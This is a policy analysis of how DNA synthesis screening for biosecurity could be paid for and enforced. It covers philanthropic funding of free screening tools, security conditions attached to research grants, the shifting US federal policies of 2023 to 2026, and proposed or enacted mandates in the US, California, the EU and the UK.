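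A lead funder commits first and accepts the risk that nobody follows. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, did roughly this for IBBIS. Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* recommended funding the launch and first three years with unrestricted money, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit. A time limit keeps the lead funder from becoming the permanent one, but other funders must commit before the money runs out.

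### Routes inside a research budget

A funder that accepts the case can pay in several ways, and each suits a different kind of cost.

A dedicated infrastructure call is a competition open only to proposals for a certain type of tool or facility. Proposals compete with one another instead of with ordinary research projects, so reviewers can judge them on reliability and likely use. However, a service that already works can miss out on funding if the next call asks for something new. The AI Safety Fund runs a similar competition for research projects. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, who received a total of more than $5 million after calls that covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and other subjects. One award went to the California Institute of Technology for using AI to detect biological threats.

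Funders can also let applicants include security in an ordinary grant budget, next to equipment and travel. A university group could use the money to check the users of a model it did not want to release openly. The money goes to the people who know the tool best, but it stops when the grant ends, and fifty groups might each build a system they could have shared. Applicants may also leave security out of the budget for fear of looking expensive, unless the funder pays for it separately.

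Overheads, the share of a grant that covers a university's general running costs, are a good way to pay for staff who serve the whole institution, such as the biosafety officers SecureDNA depends on. Baum and colleagues designed SecureDNA so that an approved laboratory can order DNA from the pathogens it studies without waiting for a manual check, but the local biosafety officer first has to sign an electronic exemption. However, a university can usually spend overheads on other things, and one with few grants receives little.

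Maintenance funding pays for staff and computing over many years. The funder reviews whether the service is reliable and still used, and does not expect novelty. NIH is already moving this way with data access. It plans to connect several biomedical databases and standardize access procedures while institutions keep control of their data (AIwire, 2025). The databases include NIH's own database of genetic and health records, where standard procedures might shorten the long waits that researchers complain about. Maintenance is probably the hardest of these routes to get approved, since it commits future budgets and gives the funder no discovery to announce.

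### Who pays for the free screening tools

IBBIS counts only two free screening tools that anyone actively maintains: SecureDNA and its own Common Mechanism. Philanthropy paid for both.

SecureDNA cuts each order into short fragments and scrambles them before they leave the provider. It then compares them with fragments of known hazards, scrambled in the same way. This keeps the customer's order, which may be a trade secret, hidden from the system, and lets experts add a new threat to the database without publishing it. Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from American, European and Chinese providers. Over 99% of the sequences passed, and every alarm the team investigated involved a pathogen closely related to a listed hazard. Such accuracy would save reviewers' time, though the team was testing its own system.

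Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), two other philanthropic organisations and an anonymous donor in mainland China funded SecureDNA. Open Philanthropy's contribution included $890,000 over three years for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three other institutions. That grant came to almost $300,000 a year, about 37 times the cost of running the prototype, which Baum and colleagues ran for about $8,000 a year. They estimated that $50,000 of hardware could handle all the world's DNA orders for five years. Neither figure includes the cost of the people who write the software and keep the hazard database current.

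SecureDNA's developers took no government money, to stay internationally neutral. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants national research agencies to pay, because a Chinese provider might distrust a hazard database funded by the US government, and an American provider might distrust one funded by the Chinese government. Agencies from several countries could pay into a common fund or give the money to an independent foundation, but they would have to agree on how much each contributes.

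The Common Mechanism shows how a security tool can run short of money after its first grant. NTI incubated the project, and IBBIS took it over, paying for it from the unrestricted grant it received at its founding in 2023. IBBIS has never received funding specifically for the software. In July 2026, IBBIS released a second version that runs 100 times faster, and companies in the United States, Europe and China use the tool. IBBIS nevertheless warned that without new funding the project would go into maintenance mode in November 2026, and it appealed for donations on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support.

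IBBIS had plenty of supporters. Its main recent funder, Sentinel Bio, made grants in July 2025 and May 2026 for standards and policy work. Apart from small contributions to overheads, none of that money supported the software or efforts to get companies to use it.

Persuading companies to adopt a free tool costs money too. In its autumn 2026 update, IBBIS reported a median of seven months from first contact to adoption. Every organisation whose progress it highlighted had met IBBIS staff in person at least once. IBBIS had funding for six months of a specialist's time to do this work. A research funder might pay a programmer but refuse to pay for visits that look like sales trips, even if the software does little good without them.

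The SBRC funds part of its work through membership fees. It has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and its members include the main industry group for DNA providers and all the major suppliers of screening tools. IBBIS's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* reports fee income of over $100,000 a year. In return, members can use the consortium's test sets to check whether their own systems meet the standard. But the fees do not cover all of the work, and IBBIS expected the consortium's money to last only until the end of 2026.

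| Activity | Smallest request for the next year | Largest request | What the smallest request would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Mechanism | $206,000 | $420,500 | One full-time developer, computing and overheads |
| SBRC standards | $162,500 | $539,800 | Continued progress, with existing resources kept available until the end of 2027 |

The largest requests total $960,300, about 3% of the lowest yearly sum that NTI wants Congress to set aside, so cost can hardly be the main obstacle. More likely, neither activity fits any funder's programme, because the software is too established to win a call for new ideas and both activities serve foreign companies as much as domestic ones.

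### What the National Academies and IFP ask of funders

The National Academies recommend that the main US research funders, including NIH, NSF and the Department of Energy, create and maintain public data sets for training AI models, support partnerships with companies to generate more data, and develop advanced AI models for biology. They also recommend that agencies holding biological databases should treat them as strategic assets, record where the data came from and pay for continuous maintenance. A partnership between government and industry could pilot a national data resource, but the Academies think sustaining it would take a dedicated organisation.

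These recommendations support the case for funding infrastructure better than the case for funding security. The Academies justify the spending mainly on the grounds of scientific competitiveness and innovation, and they want the data to be publicly accessible. They do not ask funders to restrict access to a small, dangerous fraction of the data, though a funder could do so and still follow their advice.

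The National Academies conclude only that screening methods need more research, which they want to cover how AI could improve screening and how screening affects preparations for outbreaks. They assign monitoring for dangerous combinations of data and AI ability to the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute, neither of which is mainly a research funder. An applicant who cites the Academies in support of a secure data service would therefore have to make the security case separately.

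IFP's 2026 guide is far more specific about security. It was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work that the guide recommends. Their goal is for more than 80% of companies selling DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They ask funders and founders to back cheaper customer checks, detailed standards, independent auditors, and screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences. They also want better security for benchtop machines, and say nobody works on that problem full-time. They think the field needs five times as many people.

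In the guide, IFP also sees more need to fund cheaper customer checks than cheaper sequence checks, because it thinks no provider in 2026 can credibly call sequence checks too expensive. In one study it cites, AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. If that result holds up in ordinary use, a shared service for customer checks would help a careful provider more than another free sequence checker.

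IFP ranks all of these tools below legislation, however, because a good tool reduces little risk if only a handful of companies use it. Free tools make legislation easier to pass, and the legislation then creates lasting demand for the tools. A research agency can pay for tools but cannot pass laws, so on IFP's reasoning the agency's money would achieve much less if legislators did nothing.

### Whether security is a science funder's job

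Many scientists would say that security belongs to defence and health departments, which have their own budgets and staff who understand threats. A panel of biologists that can judge whether a data service will speed up research has no special ability to judge whether the service would stop an attack. Spending on security also leaves less money for experiments.

Some research funders have already accepted some responsibility for biosecurity. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* describes signatories' commitments to review the biosecurity and biosafety of proposals before funding them, check afterwards that researchers follow good practice, and make a named person or team responsible. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* adds that each funder can adapt the commitments to its own needs. But these commitments cover only the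 risks of research that the funder supports. The Compact does not require funders to take the much bigger step of paying for a service that screens orders from people they do not fund.

US science agencies provide closer precedents. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats screening standards, databases and tools as necessary for a growing bioeconomy. The National Institutes of Health controls access to genetic records to protect the people they describe, most of whom are not scientists. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading US research universities, wants the government to act as "guardian, and steward" of research data, though AAU members would receive much of the money.

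The joint-funding example suggests a way round the objection. The research funder pays no more than the service is worth to research (£4m in the example), and a security agency judges the remaining benefit and pays for it. The research funder therefore does not have to estimate the harm from an attack or take on security as a purpose.

This rule also limits what supporters can ask of a research budget. Suppose another service costs £5m a year and is worth £0.5m to research and £6m to security. The security agency would gain £1m by buying it alone, and could ask the research funder for £0.5m at most. The independent auditors that IFP wants probably belong in this group. Free screening software may belong there too, if most scientists only get slightly cheaper DNA a little sooner.

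## The case for attaching security conditions to grants and investments

Research funders can also improve security without buying it directly, by giving money only to those who meet their security terms. Most laboratories that depend on grants will accept such terms. A grant condition is quick to introduce because it usually needs no new law, and it is cheap for the funder because grantees and their suppliers do most of the work. A provider that wants to sell DNA to thousands of publicly funded laboratories has to meet their funder's terms too.

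### From the grant clause to the loss of funds

Suppose an agency adds a clause to its grants that lets researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A university that accepts the grant becomes responsible for what its researchers buy, and it passes the clause on to any partner that shares the money. Its purchasing office blocks suppliers that do not qualify, or asks researchers to check before they order. A supplier that wants these customers formally attests that it screens orders, or submits to a test. Auditors can later compare the university's purchases with its suppliers' records, and the agency can stop payments if it finds a breach.

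The penalty falls mainly on the buyer, although the seller does the screening. This can work well because the buyer often has more to lose. At a hypothetical university with $200 million a year in federal grants, a researcher could save $500 by using a supplier that does not qualify. If the purchase carried even a one in 10,000 chance of costing the university a year's grants, the expected loss would be $20,000, or 40 times the saving. The university would have good reason to police its own orders even if inspections were rare. A funder can also act before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit against a provider comes afterward.

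How a provider responds depends on what share of its buyers are bound by the condition (the threshold was 30% in the earlier invented example) and on whether the clause requires it to screen all orders or only those from bound buyers.

### The US requirement from 2023 to 2026

US government guidance on screening was voluntary when first issued in 2010 and remained so after a 2023 revision. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI then turned it into a funding requirement, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The White House science office, OSTP, issued the details in April 2024. In its announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), OSTP wrote only of encouraging providers to screen. The binding part was the condition on the providers' federally funded customers, described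 in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* sets out what providers and manufacturers had to do. Each company had to have an authorized representative sign an attestation, then either post it publicly or send it to the customer and the funding agency. The company had to renew the attestation by 1 January each year and promise to tell its federally funded customers within 72 hours if it stopped complying. It also had to screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and protect its data. Stricter screening was due to begin on 13 October 2026.

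The Trump administration repealed the AI order in January 2025. The framework stayed online, and NIH and the Department of Energy had already written it into their funding rules. On 5 May 2025, a new executive order on the safety and security of biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new order kept the link to federal funding and called for penalties and for ways to cover buyers who receive no federal money.

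Officials missed the August 2025 deadline, and in September 2026 ASPR still listed the replacement as pending. Specialists disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues write that the May order countermanded the funding requirements, while the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that the order did not explicitly rescind the framework.

The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system, which takes full effect in October 2027. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains university staff in research compliance.

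| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | It signs its own attestation | It meets federal standards and appears on a public list |
| Who vouches for the screening system | The supplier, which chooses its own | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests it |
| Who reports worrying orders | The supplier | The supplier and the operator of the screening system |
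| How long the supplier keeps records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | Makers were to build in screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The government will also treat compliance as relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

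### What the uncertainty did to providers' plans

There is little direct evidence of how the gap affected spending on screening. Weathers (2025), of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken the market incentive to adopt screening. He gives no figures, but simple arithmetic supports his argument.

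Suppose a provider can spend $200,000 on a screening system that it could not resell. If the funding condition is enforced, having the system will let the provider keep customers worth $100,000 a year in profit for five years. If enforcement is certain, the provider gains $300,000 by investing. If it thinks enforcement is only 60% likely, its expected gain from investing now is still $100,000 (60% of $500,000, minus the $200,000 cost).

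But the provider can wait a year to see whether enforcement goes ahead. If it does, the provider loses the first year's $100,000 and then buys the system, for a gain of $200,000. If not, it spends nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 60% of $200,000, or $120,000, and the provider puts off an investment that it expects to be profitable. It will invest at once only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above two-thirds.

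Providers that had already bought a screening system were paying to run it while their rivals waited. The effect was probably smallest among the large companies, which were screening before any funding condition existed, and largest among companies still deciding whether to start.

The new policy reduces this uncertainty but does not end it. NTI points out that a future administration could revise it because it is executive policy, not law. Some change is also necessary. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, but Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who welcome it as a big step, report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical advances forced Sentinel Bio to change its screening strategy within six months. Providers can plan much more easily for standards that tighten on a known timetable than for a requirement that may disappear.

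### How the EU could use its research budget

The EU could set similar terms through its main research funding programme, Horizon Europe, which runs to the end of 2027, and through its successor, FP10. According to RAND research that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, the European Parliament and member states would agree the legislation for FP10, and the Commission's research department would then write screening into the participation rules and the model grant agreement, the standard contract that recipients sign.

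Applicants would declare in their proposals that they use compliant suppliers, and would have to document this in their purchasing records. National advisers who already help researchers with EU grants would explain the terms. The EU's Research Executive Agency would check attestations and carry out audits. If it found a breach, it could suspend the grant or declare the cost ineligible for reimbursement.

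Ineligibility is a much milder penalty than the American ones, so officials might be more willing to use it, but it may be too mild to deter violations. If a group bought €2,000 of DNA from a non-compliant supplier and auditors caught one such purchase in ten, the expected loss would be €200, which could be less than the group saved on price. The threat of suspension would have to provide most of the deterrence.

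A condition in FP10's founding legislation would be harder to withdraw than a White House policy, and providers could reasonably expect it to last for the whole programme. But RAND's version would let providers attest to their own compliance, as the United States did in 2024. It also would not cover buyers without an EU grant, though member states could cover some of them by adding the same terms to their national funding rules. RAND expects conditions to be more effective than voluntary guidance but less effective than a law.

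### Terms set by private investors

Many biotechnology companies never apply for a public grant, but most need investors. In about 2018, NTI proposed that investors make biosecurity a condition of funding new biotechnology companies, alongside their usual terms. Each company would write a plan suited to its own work, and its security budget would grow with the business. An investor could, for instance, release a second round of funding only after the company had checked who could use its design software.

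NTI estimated that biosecurity would cost a company between $2,500 and $25,000 at an early stage, and upwards of $500,000 during rapid growth. As an illustration, it calculated that 1% of the roughly $480 million invested in 38 early-stage synthetic biology deals in 2017 would provide almost $5 million for biosecurity. But the average deal was about $12.6 million, and 1% of that is $126,000, five times NTI's highest estimate for an early-stage company. A fixed percentage would make many young companies overspend. NTI concedes that the right percentage is hard to determine. An agreed plan with its own budget would probably work better.

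NTI planned a working group for 2019 to recruit investors, but named none that had already adopted a security condition, and it is unclear whether any has since. Investors may be reluctant because insisting on security spending could lower their returns, and founders with several offers can choose an investor who asks for less.

Conditions on public funding could give investors a better reason to ask about a company's security. A young DNA company that cannot get onto the US list of approved suppliers will lose federally funded customers, so its investors should want to know about its screening before they buy shares. That reason is much weaker for a company selling protein-design software, because the US policy applies only to DNA, RNA and the machines that make them.

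### Buyers outside the grant system

The US policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. According to NTI, suppliers that serve both federal grantees and private customers may screen everyone, but they are not required to. The policy encourages wider use but does not specify how to achieve it.

Supporters reply that a condition can affect far more people than it binds. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers, according to Wang (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may also adopt screening to keep access to the American market. She also recommends using federal procurement, so that the requirement would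 cover the government's own purchases as well as those of its grantees.

This is plausible for automated sequence checks. Once a company has installed the software, running every order through it costs little more than running half of them, and sorting customers by their source of funding takes extra work. But a company that competes on price could still save money on human review by reviewing only the orders it has to. Funders could prevent this by approving only suppliers that screen every customer.

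Agencies can also apply the condition to more buyers. Weathers wants it to bind the whole of any institution that receives federal money, including laboratories funded from other sources, and to apply to research funding outside the life sciences, such as industrial biotechnology. That would cover more university buyers and some companies. It would not cover buyers with no connection to public funding, and supporters of grant conditions have no good answer to this gap. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier.

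### Attestations that nobody checks

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers chose their own screening software and vouched for the results. Weathers argued that this left dangerous gaps, and called for audits and for authorised testers to place trial orders.

The earlier invented example shows how much the checks matter. The provider makes €700 a year if it screens every order and €1,000 if it screens none but keeps all its customers, so a false attestation would be worth €300 a year. If half its buyers are under the condition and it loses them for one year when caught lying, it would make €500 that year without screening, compared with €700 for an honest provider. The punishment would cost it €200, which is less than it gains from a year of undetected lying, so lying would pay even if the provider were certain to be caught afterward.

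A five-year exclusion would cost €1,000, and honesty would be the better choice whenever the chance of being caught was above 30%. Fines or prosecution for fraud would lower that threshold, so inspections could be less frequent, though they would still be necessary.

The 2026 policy addresses much of this criticism. NIST will write the standards and test both screening systems and suppliers. Operators of verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier cannot ignore a flagged order to keep the sale. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that moving from voluntary screening to verification was real progress.

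He also said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Without the money, the government could accept attestations again or delay the requirement, which would bring back the uncertainty of 2025.

Weathers suggested two ways to address the shortage. NIST could redirect money within its existing budget, or private assessors could be accredited to compete for the testing work. Private assessors could add capacity quickly. But if suppliers choose and pay them, an assessor may win more business by being lenient, so NIST would still need enough staff to check their work.

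### Duties without money

A condition can save the funder money by moving the cost to somebody else. Universities will have to take on several duties without funding to cover them. Staff must update purchasing systems, train researchers, keep evidence for auditors and make sure that partners on a grant follow the same rules. Wang reports that Esvelt expects the policy to create an enormous amount of work for biosafety officers.

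Some institutions may have duties as suppliers too. The 2024 framework applied to organisations that make and distribute DNA, and OSTP's list of these included institutions with central synthesis facilities as well as commercial laboratories. A university that makes DNA for other laboratories could therefore have to screen orders itself.

The new demands go beyond screening. In July 2026 the White House issued a separate policy on high-risk life sciences research. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that it would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The same few compliance staff are likely to handle both screening and this policy.

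Compliance will burden small institutions most. If it takes half of one person's time, at a hypothetical cost of $60,000 a year, that equals 0.03% of federal income for a university with $200 million in grants and 3% for a college with $2 million. The college might give up some research, or forbid its scientists to order anything that could raise a compliance question. Severe penalties make such caution more likely, because one laboratory's mistake could threaten the whole institution's grants.

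Supporters can fairly reply that the new system means less work for universities than taking the old one seriously would have. A buyer who doubted a supplier's attestation in 2024 had to investigate alone. Once the public list exists, a purchasing office can block every unlisted supplier in its ordering software, and most researchers will never notice. The government has also phased in the rules over 340 days, which gives universities time to prepare. Weathers proposed workshops, online guides and a help desk, which would help small institutions more than large ones.

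These measures reduce the compliance work but do not pay for what remains. A funder could let grantees charge compliance costs to the grant, or give small institutions a fixed annual sum. Paying $60,000 a year to each of 500 small colleges would cost $30 million a year, so a condition that looks free to the funder can be fairly expensive if the funder covers its full cost. Sharing compliance offices among colleges would be cheaper. If one office with an annual budget of $240,000 could serve 20 colleges, 25 offices could serve all 500 for $6 million a year.

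## The case for a legal duty on every provider

A company that sells only to privately funded customers can ignore a research funder's conditions. Supporters of a mandate say this puts careful providers at a disadvantage. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that a provider that screens occasionally has to turn away revenue, while one that doesn't may win the order. Gammack, who wrote it, runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA company that screens, and wants Congress to require its competitors to screen too.

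*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) sets out the economic argument in most detail. Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Franz is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that a mandate would end the competitive disadvantage of screening, define how much screening is enough and draw private money into better tools.

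### What changes when every provider has to screen

In the earlier invented example, a provider filled 100 orders at a margin of €10 each, and screening cost it €3 an order. If it adds the €3 to its price while its rivals screen nothing, it risks losing customers to them. Under a mandate, its rivals have a similar cost, so all the providers can raise their prices. Even if the higher price puts off 5% of customers, the provider fills 95 orders at the old margin and makes €950, compared with €700 if it screened alone and absorbed the cost.

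Under a mandate, providers pass most of the cost of compliance on to the people who buy DNA, including publicly funded laboratories. Some of the money therefore comes from research budgets, although the amount per order is small.

Nobody knows how much of the market a mandate would change. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. That matches the industry's unverified 80% figure from 2009.

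Their argument about clarity has better support. They interviewed DNA providers and scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said that the biggest cost of screening came from not knowing what counts as "good enough". Providers can't tell whether they are spending more than their competitors, and scientists don't know which orders a company will flag or what documents it will accept. This fits with providers telling RAND that staff are their main expense, since unclear rules make more work for reviewers.

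With a legal standard, a provider would know when it had done enough. Hovde and colleagues also suggest that the US health department could share its list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that screeners could clear researchers at those institutions in advance.

A clear standard also gives providers little reason to exceed it. Publishing too much detail could help malicious buyers, and Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave enough uncertainty that these buyers cannot easily tell which providers might accept an order. Regulators would have to give providers precise instructions while keeping some test results confidential.

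The argument about private investment rests on interviews with researchers developing new screening methods. Several wanted to sell their tools but said uncertainty about future requirements made it harder to raise money. Suppose a start-up needs $3 million to build a tool and expects to earn $7.5 million over five years if screening becomes compulsory, but only $1.5 million if it does not. Investors will break even on average only if the chance of a mandate is at least 25%, but once a law has passed, the investment is clearly worthwhile.

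But many providers would buy the cheapest tool that passed the government's tests. Private money would therefore go mainly into making screening cheaper, and tools would get better at detecting threats only if regulators kept making the tests harder.

### The proposals and their status in late 2026

Two of the four main measures are still proposals, one is law, and one is voluntary. Under each, companies pay for their own screening and can try to pass the cost to customers.

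| Measure | Who must comply | Who enforces it | Public help for small firms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Companies that make and sell DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and those that sell them synthesis machines | The Commerce Department checks compliance and the Attorney General can sue | Technical advice, with no money set aside | In committee |
| California's AB 1864 | Companies that make DNA, RNA or benchtop machines in California or sell them there | The state Attorney General | None | Signed on 30 September 2026 |
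| EU Biotech Act | Companies that sell products with serious potential for misuse, such as DNA from dangerous pathogens | Probably national authorities, as with most EU regulations | General support for the industry | Under negotiation |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Nobody | None announced | In use since 2024 |

S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, is the most complete of these proposals. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them at least every two years. Providers would check sequences and customers. Auditors would examine providers' records and test the providers at random intervals, and a provider that failed would have a grace period to fix the problems before losing its approved status. To limit the burden, universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless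 products would be exempt from customer checks.

The bill would also let providers ask the government for help with ambiguous orders, but it authorises no money for this help, the audits or NIST's testing. It would, however, have the White House look for gaps in biosecurity funding as part of a 90-day review of federal oversight. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) call this review a first practical step.

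A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. Suppose a large provider saves $300,000 a year by skipping human review. If the maximum payment were the only penalty, breaking the rules would be profitable unless the yearly chance of being caught was above 40%. The deterrent is stronger than that because courts could also order the company to comply, and it would lose every federally funded customer if it lost its approved status. But deterrence still depends on frequent testing, which the bill does not fund.

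Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in January 2026. A related House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

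A softer alternative, H.R. 3029, has advanced further, passing the House in July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). It would support voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents it as improving biosecurity "without regulation". As introduced, it authorised $5 million a year until 2030 for a consortium under NIST, according to Congress.wiki. Congress could combine this funding with the legal duty in S. 3741, which provides no money.

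California already requires companies to follow the federal screening framework of September 2024 and to post a public attestation that they do so. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), turns every "should" in the framework into a requirement, though the framework's stricter provisions do not take effect until October 2027. Fines can reach $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a year-long violation, which is more than the maximum in the Senate bill. However, California has no programme of audits or trial orders to check whether attestations are true.

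The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. The Commission argues that national screening rules are uneven or missing, which raises companies' costs and distorts competition. As a regulation, the Act would apply directly in every member state. Screening is a small part of the package, which also includes simpler approvals, incentives for manufacturing and easier access to finance (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A small DNA provider might benefit from the finance measures, although their stated purpose is to make the industry more competitive.

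Health ministers held their first policy debate on the Act in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. BILL's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a legislative tracker entry, lists that debate as the latest activity, with Parliament still preparing its first-reading position. The Act's popular industrial measures could help the screening rules pass, but a dispute over an unrelated part of the Act could delay them.

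Britain has not proposed a mandate. A member of the House of Lords asked the government about a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found that a mandate's benefits would exceed its costs. In a written answer in February 2026, the minister, Lord Vallance, said the government was monitoring how many organisations followed its voluntary guidance and assessing how well the guidance worked, but he did not commit to a mandate (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026).

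### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 a group of scientists, technology executives and former security officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The main organisers were IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another US think tank, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026), a repost of an announcement by the letter's media consultant. NSCEB (2026), the newsletter of a congressional commission on biotechnology, reported 69 signatories that week, and more signed later.

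FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among its signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience and Ansa, as well as Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype. The signatories call the evidence on current AI risks "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. They also want providers to keep records of orders so that investigators can trace a dangerous product that screening missed. They expect buyers to be less likely to misuse orders they know are traceable.

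Such broad support suggests that a mandate is politically possible. It is weaker evidence that the cost is reasonable, because most of the signatories would not pay it. The AI companies would have no new duties, and most of the DNA companies that signed already screen. The letter includes no request for public money to help companies that do not yet screen.

### Regulatory capture and the burden on start-ups

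Some policymakers distrust a regulation that large companies ask for. Senator Tom Cotton's office names Twist Bioscience, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks among the supporters of S. 3741, along with Aclid, which sells screening services. The fear is that established companies would use a mandate to raise costs for newcomers, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Hovde and colleagues write that few experts consider this a serious risk. Hopkins, who supports enforceable requirements, nevertheless lists it among the main policy challenges.

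Hovde and colleagues reply that the market is too competitive to capture. About four companies control much of the bulk trade, but they owe their position to cheap large-scale manufacturing, which keeps out newcomers more effectively than screening does. Dozens of smaller companies sell long or difficult sequences, which cost so much to make that screening is a small share of the companies' costs.

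That describes the present market well, but a new manufacturing method could let a small company challenge the leaders. The fixed costs of screening would then matter more, because they weigh most on small providers.

Large companies also have a legitimate reason to want a mandate. Industry representatives told Hovde and colleagues that even a near miss could damage the reputation of every provider, including careful ones. But a company that already screens gains from almost any rule that binds its rivals, so its support is little evidence that the rule is good. It matters more whether the rule's details raise rivals' costs without reducing risk, as a requirement to use a particular commercial product would. A rule that set the share of dangerous test orders providers must catch, and let them choose how, would leave much less room for favouritism.

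ARI also has a stake in this dispute. Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* announced ARI's endorsement of S. 3741 the day after Hovde and colleagues published their report.

Part of their reply on cost depends on free screening tools. Only two are maintained, and one of them was short of money in late 2026. If its maintainers could not pay for the upgrades needed to pass NIST's tests, small providers would have to buy a commercial tool, perhaps from a company that had lobbied for the mandate. A government that makes screening compulsory therefore has a much stronger reason to pay for maintaining a free tool.

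Hovde and colleagues also want lighter paperwork for start-ups. Small companies often work closely with each customer on a specialised order, so they already know who is buying and why, and could document that. This would save money, but it relies on a young company's judgement of customers it needs to keep. Exempting small companies altogether would be worse, because malicious buyers could order from them instead.

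Public money would be a safer way to reduce the burden. Paying 100 small providers $50,000 each would cost $5 million a year, the same as H.R. 3029's original authorisation for its consortium. The payments could shrink as a company grew.

### Orders beyond the law's reach

A mandate could also push more orders abroad. Scientists told Hovde and colleagues that US laboratories already send a growing share of cheap bulk orders to China. By January 2026, only one Chinese gene synthesis company had attested that it follows the US framework, though others belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

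S. 3741 would cover foreign companies that sell to people in the United States, so a provider could not avoid the rules by moving its factory abroad. Hovde and colleagues put the US share of the world market at 55%, so foreign companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply. Franz argues in the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026) that a mandate would protect American companies, because rivals that refused to screen would lose access to their largest market.

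This is convincing for companies with a US office and a brand to protect. It is less convincing for a small foreign seller with no American assets, because a US court would struggle to collect any money from it. The bill restricts only purchases made by recipients of federal money. For all other purchases, it relies on the seller to comply.

The bill also leaves out DNA that American companies sell abroad. NTI wants the final law to cover both those sales and resellers. California's law already covers everything a company makes in the state, wherever the customer is.

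Machines that laboratories already own are another gap. Wang cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the federal policy of November 2026 applies only to new benchtop machines and encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones. S. 3741 likewise puts its duties on those who make or sell the machines. The government could simply pay for a public buyback, which is true of few other parts of a mandate.

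### A patchwork of state rules

Gammack praises California for acting but warns that different state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. More state rules may follow. New York's Assembly passed a bill on DNA providers in March 2026 and sent it to the state Senate, according to PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* (2026).

The open letter's signatories thought states could avoid a patchwork of rules by copying existing federal and industry guidelines. California did this, but the White House replaced the 2024 framework 36 days after the governor signed AB 1864. The state law recognises only the September 2024 version, so companies must follow that version until the legislature changes the law.

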